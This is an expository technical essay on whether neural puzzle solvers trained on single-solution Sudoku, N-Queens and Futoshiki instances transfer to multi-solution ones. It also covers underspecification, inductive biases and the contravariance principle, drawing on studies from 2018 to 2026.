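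The proof turns a formula with many solutions into one with a single solution by adding random constraints. Each constraint picks a random set of variables, and a coin toss decides whether the number of true variables in the set must be odd or even. Each constraint removes half of the solutions on average. In the 4×4 grid with two solutions, the solutions differ in 8 of the 64 variables. Half of the time, a random set contains an odd number of those eight, and then exactly one solution remains.

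Nobody knows in advance how many constraints a formula needs, so the method tries every number from zero up to the number of variables. If the formula has a solution, the probability that at least one attempt leaves exactly one solution is at least 1/4. Any solution that remains also solves the original formula. A fast algorithm for formulas with a unique solution would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all of SAT, which would add constraints, run the first algorithm, check the result, and repeat if necessary. Most computer scientists believe that no fast randomised algorithm for SAT exists.

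A single attempt at the conversion is unreliable. For a formula with n variables, choosing the number of constraints at random succeeds with a probability of the order of 1/n. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues showed in *Is Valiant–Vazirani’s Isolation Probability Improvable?* that an efficient method with a success probability above 2/3 would imply that small circuits could solve every problem in NP, which most experts consider unlikely. The theorem still holds because repeating the conversion makes up for the low success rate.

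Knowing that the solution is unique can make a particular puzzle much easier. *Uniqueness* gives a Sudoku that is very difficult without the uniqueness argument and very easy with it. But this knowledge can't make every uniquely solvable SAT formula easy unless SAT as a whole has a fast randomised algorithm. A solver that does well on hard single-solution instances may therefore have achieved something substantial, even if it fails when there are several solutions.

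The amount of work required depends on the instances, and the theorem offers little guidance about particular ones. It concerns the hardest formulas and how the work grows as formulas get larger. A Sudoku benchmark has grids of one fixed size, and its puzzles may be far from the worst case. Two simple rules were enough for 88.5% of Salvatori and Forasassi's test puzzles, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't show that a network with a high score on difficult puzzles must be searching, because it doesn't cover how a trained network arrives at its answers.

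The theorem also gives no reason to expect that a network that solves single-solution puzzles will solve puzzles with more than one solution. The proof assumes an algorithm that is correct on every uniquely solvable formula, whereas a trained network makes errors and handles only the puzzles it was built for. HRM and TRM, for example, cannot accept a new rule such as a random parity constraint.

An outer program could, however, add ordinary clues instead. For the two-solution grid, it could write a 1 in row 1, column 1, give the network the resulting single-solution puzzle and check the answer against the rules. For harder grids, it might have to add several clues and start again whenever a wrong guess left no solution. If the network were reliable enough on single-solution puzzles, the two together would be a general procedure for Sudoku. But the program chooses between the two solutions,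 so the network alone might still fail on the original grid.

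## Experiments that move solvers from one solution to several

Researchers have moved neural solvers from puzzles with one solution to puzzles with several in two ways. Some train a network only on single-solution puzzles and test it on multi-solution ones, to see how far the learned procedure extends. Others include multi-solution puzzles in the training data as well. The target solutions can then conflict, because a puzzle with five solutions may be paired with any of the five.

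A low score means something different in each design. In the first, the network was never trained on puzzles with more than one solution. In the second, it was trained on thousands of them, and that training may have taught it to mix different solutions to the same puzzle.

### Training on one solution, testing on several

The Sudoku solver whose accuracy collapsed in Nandwani and colleagues' 2020 tests was the Recurrent Relational Network, which other researchers had published in 2018. It treats the 81 cells as points in a graph and links each cell to the others in its row, column and box. Linked cells exchange messages 32 times, and the network scores the nine digits for each cell. Its training set had 180,000 single-solution puzzles.

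Puzzles with several solutions tend to have fewer clues, so a low score might only mean that the network is bad at emptier grids. Nandwani and colleagues therefore matched the number of clues across the two kinds of puzzle. They took single-solution puzzles with 17 clues, the minimum for a unique solution, and removed one clue from each, which guarantees more than one solution. They then put back between 1 and 18 digits from the original solution and kept the grids that still had at least two solutions. They sampled these evenly across clue counts from 17 to 34, the same range and distribution as in their single-solution puzzles. They dropped grids with more than 50 solutions, and the multi-solution grids in the test set had 13.7 solutions on average.

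On this test set, the published network solved 94.3% of the single-solution puzzles and 24.5% of the multi-solution ones, although any valid grid counted as correct. The 96% in the paper's introduction is a slightly different figure for the same network. The number of clues was the same in both halves of the test, so it cannot explain the 70-point gap. The arrangement of the clues may still have contributed, because a 30-clue grid with several solutions has to leave some group of cells interchangeable, which a 30-clue grid with one solution never does.

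Nandwani and colleagues also trained their own network of the same design on only the 10,000 single-solution puzzles in their training set. This baseline, which they call "Unique", solved 89.2% of the single-solution test puzzles and 66.4% of the multi-solution ones. It did much better on multi-solution puzzles than the published network, and they attribute this to when they stopped training it. They chose the stopping point by accuracy on a development set that included multi-solution puzzles, so they stopped before the network had specialised too far in single-solution ones.

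The 66.4% is therefore not a clean measure of transfer, since multi-solution puzzles helped to select the network. The published network was trained on 18 times as many single-solution puzzles. It scored five points higher on single-solution puzzles but 42 points lower on multi-solution ones. A developer who tracked only the single-solution score would have seen an improvement and missed the much larger drop.

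The same baseline gave mixed results on two other puzzles, Futoshiki and N-Queens. In Futoshiki, each digit appears once in every row and column, and inequality signs link some neighbouring cells. Nandwani and colleagues trained on 5×5 Futoshiki grids and tested on 6×6 ones. For N-Queens, they trained on 10×10 boards and tested on 11×11 ones, all with five queens already placed. For both puzzles, they switched to the Neural Logic Machine, a network that learns logical rules that can apply to boards of any size. When they trained only on single-solution instances, accuracy was 67.6% on single-solution Futoshiki and 19.1% on multi-solution Futoshiki. The drop on N-Queens was smaller, from 75.1% to 66.9%.

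### How conflicting targets do harm

Nandwani and colleagues added multi-solution puzzles to a Sudoku network's training data in two ways, and both lowered its accuracy on such puzzles. The network trained without them solved 66.4% of the multi-solution test puzzles. When the researchers picked one solution of each training puzzle at random and used it as the target throughout, the network solved 13.7%. When they trained on every stored solution, up to five per puzzle, it solved 9.1%.

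Even with one fixed target per puzzle, similar puzzles end up with incompatible targets, because nothing in the grid indicates which solution the researchers picked. A network that predicts cells independently tends to mix these solutions.

An empty 5×5 board has 10 solutions, and each square holds a queen in exactly 2 of them. Suppose a network trains only on correct solutions, marks each square separately as "queen" or "empty", and learns these frequencies perfectly. It gives every square a 20% chance of holding a queen, picks the more likely option each time, and returns a board with no queens.

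One way to remove the conflict is to train only on the stored solution closest to the network's current prediction. Nandwani and colleagues call this MinLoss and show with a small example how it can get stuck on a wrong answer. A classifier has to label ten points on a line as 0 or 1. Five points at position 1 and one point at −2 must be labelled 1, while four points at −1 may have either label. Labelling everything 1 would be correct. But if the classifier starts by labelling everything left of zero as 0, the closest acceptable label for the four points at −1 is also 0, so training reinforces that label. The boundary settles at −0.55, and the point at −2 remains mislabelled.

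The main method, SelectR, uses a second network to choose among the stored solutions. This network compares each solution with the first network's prediction and assigns it a probability, which determines how much that solution counts in training. The second network's reward is the number of cells in which the favoured solution matches the prediction, so it learns to favour targets that the first network can reach easily. Unlike MinLoss, SelectR can favour a solution other than the closest one, and early in training it did so for 3–10% of the puzzles.

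The table gives the accuracy on multi-solution test instances, averaged over three training runs.

| Puzzle | Single-solution training only | One fixed random target | Closest target (MinLoss) | SelectR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 66.4% | 13.7% | 76.9% | 81.7% |
| Futoshiki | 19.1% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 71.6% |
| N-Queens | 66.9% | 61.1% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

All the networks in a row have the same design, predict the parts of the answer independently, and score almost the same on single-solution Sudokus. The network with one fixed random target solved 87.5% of those, and the SelectR network solved 88.7%, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. On multi-solution puzzles, however, the first solved about one in seven and the second solved four in five. Solvers with nearly the same score on single-solution puzzles can therefore use very different procedures.

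SelectR closed the gap between single-solution and multi-solution instances on N-Queens but left a gap of seven points on Sudoku. Nandwani and colleagues also found that every method they checked for this did worse on Sudokus with more solutions. But among the multi-solution puzzles, those with more solutions also had fewer clues, so either difference could have caused the decline.

### Learning the rules instead of the solutions

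Defresne, Barbe and Schiex (2023), in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*, avoid the conflict with a hybrid solver. They trained a network to learn the constraints of Sudoku and left the solving to a conventional exact solver. The network receives the positions of two cells and returns a table of penalties, one for each pair of digits the cells might hold. For two cells in the same row, it should learn a penalty for equal digits and none for different ones. The exact solver then uses the clues and these penalties to search for the grid with the lowest total penalty.

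Different solutions of one puzzle cause no problem here, because they all obey the same rules. Defresne and colleagues trained their hybrid on 1,000 of the multi-solution grids from Nandwani and colleagues, drawing one of each grid's stored solutions at random in each pass. After about 12 minutes of training, the hybrid solved all 256 test grids. That score alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%. But the learned costs can also be turned into yes-or-no rules, and with these the solver could list every solution of every test grid, which is much better evidence that the network had learned the right constraints.

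In training, the network predicts each cell of a finished Sudoku grid from the other 80, which it can do using only the rule for rows, columns or boxes. In an earlier experiment on single-solution puzzles, the standard training loss therefore did not require the network to learn all three rules, and the network failed completely on the test puzzles. Hiding ten other randomly chosen cells for each prediction fixed this, because the network then needed the remaining rules too.

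The 100% score shows that multi-solution grids are no harder for a system with correct rules and a proper search. It provides little evidence about networks such as HRM and TRM, which also have to learn the search.

### Letting a recursive model choose

Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, kept the learned search but allowed it to take different paths. Their Generative Recursive Reasoning Model (GRAM) resembles TRM, with one important addition. At each main update it computes a new state u as usual and then adds random noise ε:

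h = u + ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(u) and variance σ²(u)

The network learns both the mean and the variance of the noise, so the noise can push the state in a useful direction as well as vary it.

GRAM's way of handling several targets lies in how it learns this noise. During training, the noise comes from a second distribution that also depends on the target solution. The state can therefore carry information about which solution the training example wants. The training error has two parts:

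error = cross-entropy + β × KL(noise with the target ‖ noise without the target)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two noise distributions differ, and β sets its weight. This term trains the ordinary distribution to match the one that depends on the target. At test time GRAM uses only the ordinary one. Two conflicting targets for the same puzzle can then correspond to different draws of the noise, whereas TRM would be trained to give different answers from exactly the same state.

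On the single-solution puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme, TRM solved 83.6% and GRAM 86.6% with one attempt per puzzle. These are averages over three training runs, and the difference is no larger than the spread between runs. On 8×8 N-Queens, TRM solved 66.8% of the boards and GRAM 99.5%.

The N-Queens data contain many conflicting targets. Baek and colleagues took all 92 solutions of the 8×8 puzzle, removed five, six or seven queens in every possible way, and used the original board as the target each time. Each solution yields 92 partial boards, for a total of 8,464 examples, which matches the combined size of the training and test sets. A partial board with five solutions therefore appears five times, with five different targets. Partial boards have an average of 1.65 targets on 8×8 and 2.93 on 10×10.

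The gap was much wider on the 10×10 boards, where TRM solved 17.5%, HRM 37.8% and GRAM 89.7%. Baek and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of a board's valid solutions that a model finds in 20 attempts. GRAM's coverage was 89.7% on 8×8 boards and 57.5% on 10×10 boards, while TRM's was 22.6% and 2.0%. TRM is deterministic, so more attempts cannot raise its coverage.

The deterministic models' low accuracy is more informative than their low coverage, since they needed to produce only one valid board to be correct. Baek and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the conflicting targets, which a deterministic model has to collapse into a single output. When they grouped the 8×8 boards by number of solutions, the accuracy of HRM, TRM and a third deterministic model fell steadily as the number rose, while GRAM's stayed flat.

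Several of their other results fit this explanation:

- An ordinary autoregressive Transformer, which has no recursive updates but can link its choices, solved 96.3% of the 8×8 boards and 90.0% of the 10×10 ones.
- Size did not help a network that predicts the whole board in one pass. With 27 million parameters it solved 40.4% of the 8×8 boards, and with 100 million it solved 40.2%.
- When Baek and colleagues fixed the mean of GRAM's noise at zero, its single-attempt accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme remained 86.6%, but on 8×8 N-Queens it fell to 60.2%. Random variation alone was not enough where solutions competed.

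Repeated refinement probably helps, in addition to the ability to make linked choices. On graph colouring with ten vertices, where a training graph has 8.73 stored colourings on average, the autoregressive model's answers broke about 102 constraints across the test set, while GRAM's broke about 31.

Baek and colleagues trained TRM on the multi-solution boards, so its 66.8% is not evidence that it failed to transfer from one solution to several. The score does not show how a TRM trained only on the single-solution boards would have done. N-Queens also differs from Sudoku in more than its number of solutions.

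### Two Sudoku studies from 2026

Two later studies ran both designs on Sudoku-Extreme, and their results point in opposite directions.

In October 2026, researchers working on recursive reasoning models removed clues at random from the training puzzles until each had at least two solutions. They kept the original solution as the only target. They compared models trained on these ambiguous puzzles with standard models on the full single-solution test set and on a separate set of 3,072 puzzles with clues removed, counting any valid grid as correct.

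Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, made a similar comparison with a different kind of network. The network starts with random noise in the blank cells and repeatedly refines it, while a hidden memory carries information from step to step. During training, the blank cells contain the target solution blended with noise. They hid some of the clues to create puzzles with several solutions, and they too kept the original solution as the target. They scored the first grid that stayed the same for five steps.

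| Network | Training puzzles | Single-solution test | Multi-solution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | One solution | 86.0% | 99.25% |
| Recursive model | Several solutions | 60.4% | 49.8% |
| Diffusion-trained network | One solution | 96.0% | 83.4% |
| Diffusion-trained network | Several solutions | 18.0% | 97.3% |

The 99.25% result appears to contradict the one from 2020. Both networks were trained only on single-solution puzzles and tested on puzzles with several solutions, but the earlier one solved 24.5% of them and the later one solved almost all. The recursive model even did better on these than on the original puzzles.

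However, the two tests differ in important ways. Nandwani and colleagues put digits back so that their multi-solution puzzles had as many clues as the others. The 2026 researchers removed clues without replacing any, and checked only that each puzzle had at least two solutions. Sudoku-Extreme puzzles are also very hard, and removing a clue can make one easier, because a solver that would have missed the only solution may now reach another.

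Conventional solvers behave this way. Nandwani and colleagues remarked in 2020 that problems with many solutions were easy for such solvers but seemed hard for neural models. The recursive model is a counterexample to the claim about neural models. Its 99.25% comes from one training run, but with 3,072 puzzles the sampling error is only about 0.3 points. A network trained only on single-solution puzzles can evidently learn a procedure that also works on puzzles with several solutions, at least when the puzzles are made in this way.

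Training on the ambiguous puzzles halved the recursive model's accuracy on puzzles with clues removed, from 99.25% to 49.8%. The ambiguous puzzles had emptier grids, so training on them should have helped on this test, if anything. Conflicting targets are the most likely cause of the drop.

The same researchers found stronger evidence for this in mazes. Maze-Hard has mazes with several shortest paths but stores only one path for each. They kept the mazes the same and changed only the targets. With one randomly chosen shortest path per maze, the model returned a valid shortest path for 53.1% of the test mazes. With eight random paths per maze as separate examples, it did so for 23.0%. Training on the closest of eight paths raised this to 64.2%. When the targets were how often each cell appears on a shortest path, it fell to 7.8%. Drozdova and colleagues cite an exact-match score of 85.3% for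 TRM with the original paths. Since the mazes and their solutions were the same throughout, neither clues nor the number of solutions can explain these differences.

The original paths probably work better because one program chose them all in a way a network can learn to predict. But consistent targets are not always enough. The researchers also trained the recursive model on the ambiguous Sudokus with the smallest solution as the target, comparing solutions digit by digit from the top left. Accuracy on puzzles with clues removed rose from 49.8% to 70.4%, but accuracy on the original puzzles dropped from 60.4% to 35.1%. A rule like this removes the ambiguity but makes the task harder in another way, since a solver has to rule out every smaller solution to be sure of the right one.

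The diffusion-trained network did not have the same problem. After training on puzzles with several solutions, it solved 97.3% of such puzzles, even though each had only one stored target. This may be because its training input contains a noisy copy of the target, which gives the network some information about the solution it should produce. GRAM's training noise provides similar information.

Surprisingly, it scored only 18.0% on single-solution puzzles, far worse than the network trained on them. With enough clues hidden, a grid may have so many solutions that almost any careful way of filling it in succeeds. A network trained on such grids would have little need to learn how to recover from a wrong choice, which Sudoku-Extreme constantly requires. This explanation is a guess, since Drozdova and colleagues did not report how many solutions their puzzles had. They call the experiment exploratory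 because the number and position of the clues also differed, and the 18.0% score varied by 11 points between training runs. Still, the result suggests that multi-solution puzzles are not always the harder test, since a network can pass them and fail on puzzles with one solution.

In the other direction, the network trained on single-solution puzzles dropped from 96.0% to 83.4%. In more than half of these failures, the network did not settle on a grid within 2,000 steps. Only 0.6% of all runs settled permanently on an invalid grid.

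### Weighing the explanations

Conflicting targets explain the results of the second design well. They explain why the Sudoku network did worse when its training included multi-solution puzzles, and why TRM and GRAM differed on N-Queens. The maze experiment comes closest to isolating their effect. But they cannot explain why the network published in 2018 failed or why the Futoshiki network fell to 19.1%, because neither had trained on a puzzle with more than one solution.

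Architecture matters, but it does not alone determine whether a network fails on puzzles with several solutions. The contrast with the autoregressive model suggests that conflicting targets are a problem for networks that predict cells separately. But Nandwani and colleagues obtained results ranging from 9.1% to 81.7% on multi-solution Sudokus with one design, depending only on how they trained it. The recursive model that reached 99.25% also had to output a single deterministic grid.

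A difference in the number of clues is the easiest explanation to test, but most studies don't rule it out. Only Nandwani and colleagues matched the number of clues, and their gap remained. In the N-Queens data, boards with more solutions generally have fewer queens already placed, so the steady decline in the deterministic models' accuracy could be partly due to emptier boards. GRAM's accuracy stays flat on the same boards, which makes this less likely to be the main cause.

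The 2020 results on Futoshiki and N-Queens suggest that the number of solutions matters less than the kind of puzzle. Multi-solution test instances averaged 2.4 solutions in Futoshiki and 2.2 in N-Queens. Both experiments used the same kind of network, yet accuracy fell by 48 points in one and by 8 in the other.

The transfer from one solution to several is therefore still poorly understood. Training for too long on single-solution puzzles is a plausible cause of the problem in the 2020 case, but the recursive model also trained only on such puzzles and did not show the problem. Testing that model on the grids that Nandwani and colleagues released would help separate the effect of the network from that of the puzzles, especially if the results were grouped by number of clues and number of solutions.

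## When a task fixes the rule and not only the answer

In Nandwani and colleagues' experiments, Sudoku networks with almost the same score on single-solution puzzles behaved very differently on puzzles with several solutions. The single-solution puzzles determined what belonged in each grid but not which rule the network had learned. A set of answers can determine the rule, depending on which instances it covers and which rules the learner can represent.

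### Two missing labels

A Boolean function of three bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight inputs from 000 to 111, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose a learner has the correct labels for six inputs:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |

Every input has exactly one correct label, but four of the 256 functions fit the six known labels, one for each way of labelling the remaining inputs, 110 and 111. Two of the four assign 0 to 110 and two assign 1, and the same goes for 111. Someone who considered all 256 functions equally likely at the start would still have even odds on each missing label.

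Now suppose the learner can represent only linear functions:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ (mod 2)

Each coefficient is 0 or 1, so there are only eight such functions. "Mod 2" means the result is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The labels of 100, 010 and 001 equal a₁, a₂ and a₃ respectively. In the table these are 1, 0 and 1, so the rule is x₁ + x₃ mod 2, which gives 110 the label 1 and 111 the label 0. This learner can work out all eight labels from these three, which the unrestricted learner could not do even from six.

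The three inputs must be linearly independent. Here that means none is 000, no two are the same, and none is the sum of the other two. The inputs 100, 010 and 110 don't qualify, because 110 is the sum of the other two. For a linear function, its label therefore follows from theirs, so it adds no information and a₃ remains undetermined.

The restriction helps only if the true rule is linear. Suppose the correct label is 1 exactly when the first two bits are both 1. Then 100, 010 and 001 all have the label 0, and the only linear rule that fits them labels every input 0. The linear learner therefore gets 110 and 111 wrong.

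Neural networks can usually represent a vast number of rules, but training reaches some more easily than others. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, call the factors behind such preferences inductive biases and explain them with an invented word. A learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick" may conclude that the word means "triangle" or "blue object". Both meanings fit the example, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive biases.

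### Rules consistent with the evidence

Let H be the set of rules that a learner can represent and E the instances for which there is evidence. The rules consistent with the evidence are those that give a valid answer on every instance in E:

R(E) = {f in H : f(x) is in S(x) for every x in E}

Unless every rule in R(E) gives a valid answer on a new instance, the evidence alone doesn't show that the learner will answer that instance correctly. If some rules give a valid answer and others don't, predicting a correct answer also requires an argument about which rules the learner tends to acquire.

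The evidence may support a claim about a new instance without fixing the rule. If the linear learner's only examples are 100 with label 1 and 010 with label 0, two rules remain, x₁ and x₁ + x₃. Both give 110 the label 1, so that prediction is safe, but they give 001 different labels. If an instance has several solutions, the evidence may support the claim that the learner will solve it even when the remaining rules return different answers, as long as all of those answers are valid.

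This gives a more precise version of the earlier argument's fourth premise, that only a general procedure would produce the answers to a Sudoku benchmark. If E contains only single-solution grids, R(E) can include both a rule that searches properly and a rule that mixes two solutions whenever a grid has two. Adding more single-solution grids cannot remove the second rule, because it is right on all of them. A different kind of evidence can remove an unwanted rule, as the extra hidden cells did in Defresne and colleagues' training.

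Trained models make mistakes, so in practice few belong to R(E) exactly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use a looser version, which contains all the models that a training procedure could return with nearly the same error on new data of the same kind as the training data. They call the procedure underspecified if there are many such models.

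### Two rules for English questions

In a well-known language test, a network must turn a statement into a question. Each statement has one correct answer, but two rules fit the training data. For "the newts do see my yak who does fly", the question is "do the newts see my yak who does fly?" A network can get this right by moving the main verb's auxiliary, which is the correct rule of English, or by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence.

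The two rules produce different questions when a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". The correct rule moves "do" to the front, while the other rule moves "don't" and produces "don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" McCoy and colleagues left all such questions out of the training data and the ordinary test, then used them in a separate test to see which rule each network had learned.

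They trained 100 copies of each type of network. Three types that differed only in their recurrent unit, the part that updates the network's memory after each word, had a median score of 100% on the ordinary test. In the separate test, the median share of questions that began with the correct auxiliary was 64% for the simplest unit, 17% for the second and 1% for the third. Among copies with the simplest unit, the share ranged from 17% to 90%, depending only on the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

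Only networks given the correct grammatical structure of each sentence were biased towards the correct rule both in this task and in a second one, on verb tenses. McCoy and colleagues therefore suggested that learning such rules in a human-like way may require an architecture with grammatical structure built in, at least when the network learns from text alone.

Later work showed the right data can have a similar effect. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained ordinary Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 50 random seeds. They kept the question examples the same and changed only a side task in which the network repeats a statement word for word. When the side task contained no interrupted sentences, none of the 50 networks learned the correct rule for questions. When it contained only interrupted sentences, the networks strongly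 favoured the correct rule. All the networks scored 100% on the ordinary test.

The copied sentences changed which of the two rules the network tended to learn. They did not logically exclude the wrong rule, since a network could copy them perfectly and still move the first auxiliary in questions. Qin and colleagues suggest that a network can more easily predict the next word in an interrupted sentence if it tracks grammatical structure, and that it then also uses this structure for questions.

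When the side task mixed both kinds of sentence, the random seed could decide the outcome. The networks that stabilised scored either 100% or 0% on the separating test. Others kept switching between the rules during training while their score on the ordinary test stayed the same, so the rule a researcher found would depend on when training stopped. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied the same task with 80 seeds per setting and also describes results clustered at two extremes.

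### A coin at the end of the level

Two rules can also fit the same rewards. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent earns points only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to avoid the obstacles and reach the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

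The training levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go right", and the agent learned something closer to "go right". It still avoided obstacles competently in new levels, so the problem was not simply that it couldn't cope with them. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

A model can also learn the intended rule from training data that fits other rules too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. Those levels were also consistent with a rule such as "go to the last fifth of the level and look for a coin there", but going to the coin was apparently easier to learn.

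The opposite happened in a maze game where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. Going straight to the corner no longer always worked, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An imperfect rule can persist if it earns nearly as much reward as the right one.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a result of this kind. Training usually maximises average reward, which can produce the wrong goal if the situations that separate it from the right one are rare enough. If one CoinRun level in 10,000 has its coin away from the end, an agent that misses all those coins loses only 0.001 points per level on average. The proposed remedy is to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible score. Missing a moved coin gives a regret of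 10 points on that level, so a procedure that searches for high-regret levels will select such levels for training, but only if the set of possible levels includes them.

### Equally accurate models

D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which a learner can't tell two rules apart, even with perfect data and when fitting the right kind of rule. In a standard epidemic model, an infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for an average of D days. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case numbers determine only this difference.

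For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. With the first pair, the number of people infected at once peaks at about 6% of the population, and with the second at about 30%. More early case numbers would not help distinguish the two pairs, just as the label of 110 didn't help the linear learner that already had 100 and 010.

They found a similar problem in large image classifiers. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On new ImageNet photographs, the networks scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's score on the normal photographs poorly predicted its score on the altered ones.

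The spread between the 50 networks on the pixelated images suggests that the training data was compatible with several rules. If all the networks had done equally badly, the likely explanation would have been that the data favoured a rule that fails on those images. The networks differed little on brightened images, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found an even larger contrast in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they trained a model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, starting from the same weights. The random seed mainly changed the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. On new audiobook recordings, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers,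 they differed by up to 8.57 percentage points, and the model with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest error rate on Common Voice.

Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequally each model treated different groups of speakers. These inequalities varied more between runs with 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings than with 100 hours of the same kind. They varied less when the training set grew to 960 hours and became more diverse. The researchers could not separate the effects of amount and diversity, and six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Still, the results give no reason to expect that more data of the same kind will always make trained models more alike.

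### The case for harder tasks

In the question and CoinRun experiments, a simple shortcut fitted all the training data. A harder task may leave fewer shortcuts. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to do it, and the more any two successful networks will have in common. They called this the contravariance principle. If it holds, we can infer more about a network's mechanism from success on a hard task than from success on an easy one.

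This is a serious argument for difficult single-solution benchmarks. A test that included 6×6 boards would expose the 5-Queens trick, and a program with only the two simplest Sudoku rules would get stuck on most of Sudoku-Extreme. A small network that solves most of those puzzles must have learned something more powerful than those two rules. What it learned may also work on tasks with several solutions, as it did for one of the recursive models.

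The original principle was informal. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved mathematical versions of it. They compare two networks, A and B, that do the same task. Their first theorem assumes that a linear map plus a constant converts A's internal activity into B's at two neighbouring layers. Such a map could in principle mix all the units of a layer together. The theorem shows that on a hard task many individual units must nevertheless match one to one:

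share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m(ε) ÷ d

Here d is the number of units in A's layer, and m(ε) is the smallest number of units with a nonlinear effect that a network needs in that layer to keep its error at or below ε. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% must have a counterpart in the other network. A task is hard in this sense if it needs many units.

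A second theorem shows that if the final layers of two networks match up to such a map, their earlier layers match unit by unit, except for a negligible share of possible weight settings. The theorem requires both networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no layer has redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to test whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional weight settings. Minimality is a demanding condition because modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, which D'Amour and colleagues regard as a source of underspecification.

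Even if the principle is right, it concerns how similar successful networks are to each other, and they could all share a procedure that relies on puzzles having a unique solution. The uniqueness argument can make a very hard Sudoku easy, so harder single-solution puzzles might favour such a procedure. The number of units a task needs also differs from how hard a puzzle is for a conventional solver, so a benchmark that requires a lot of backtracking does not necessarily have a high m(ε).

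### Measuring how much solutions differ

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the contravariance principle on 3,400 small recurrent networks. Solution degeneracy is the extent to which networks that do a task equally well do it in different ways. The networks learned one of four tasks:

- remembering the last signal on each of several channels
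- comparing two pulses separated by a delay
- producing a wave of a given frequency
- keeping track of a position from speed and direction

For each condition, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks from different starting weights and stopped each one soon after its error reached a fixed threshold. They then compared the networks' dynamics, weights and behaviour. To compare dynamics, they measured how similarly the networks' internal activity developed over time. To compare weights, they measured the distance between the networks' connections after matching up their units as well as possible. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the sequences, or of the delay in the comparison task, and measured how much the errors varied between networks.

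The researchers made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. They also varied three properties of the networks and their training, including the strength of feature learning, which is how far a network reshapes its internal features instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. The table shows how each change affected the differences between networks.

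| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The first row supports the principle, and the effect on dynamics appeared in all four tasks. The greater distance between weights is consistent with the principle, because different weights can produce the same computation. Huang and colleagues also found that harder tasks moved the weights further from their random starting points, which helps explain this distance.

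The second row shows that stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics on the training task more alike but their behaviour on longer sequences less alike. The researchers suspect that these networks had adapted too closely to the training data. Huang and Rajan (2026), in an article about the study, stress that similar internal dynamics do not guarantee consistent behaviour on new kinds of input.

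The behavioural measure is the standard deviation of the networks' errors, so 50 networks that all failed equally badly would count as perfectly consistent. More agreement on longer sequences is therefore not by itself evidence that harder tasks produce more general rules. Longer sequences also test only one kind of change. Huang and colleagues leave for future work the tasks that have several qualitatively different solutions, although those tasks would show most directly which solution a network tends to learn.

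Other studies confirm that networks can be alike in some ways and differ in others. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task developed several different internal structures, but in most runs one group of units stayed largely separate from the rest.

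The similarity between networks may also come partly from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a test in which researchers trained a network on a standard task, then trained further networks with a penalty for internal activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier ones. These later networks solved the same tasks with different dynamics, holding information in patterns of activity that changed over time instead of the usual stable ones. Some also did better under difficult new conditions. The tasks therefore allowed other mechanisms, which ordinary training tended not to find.

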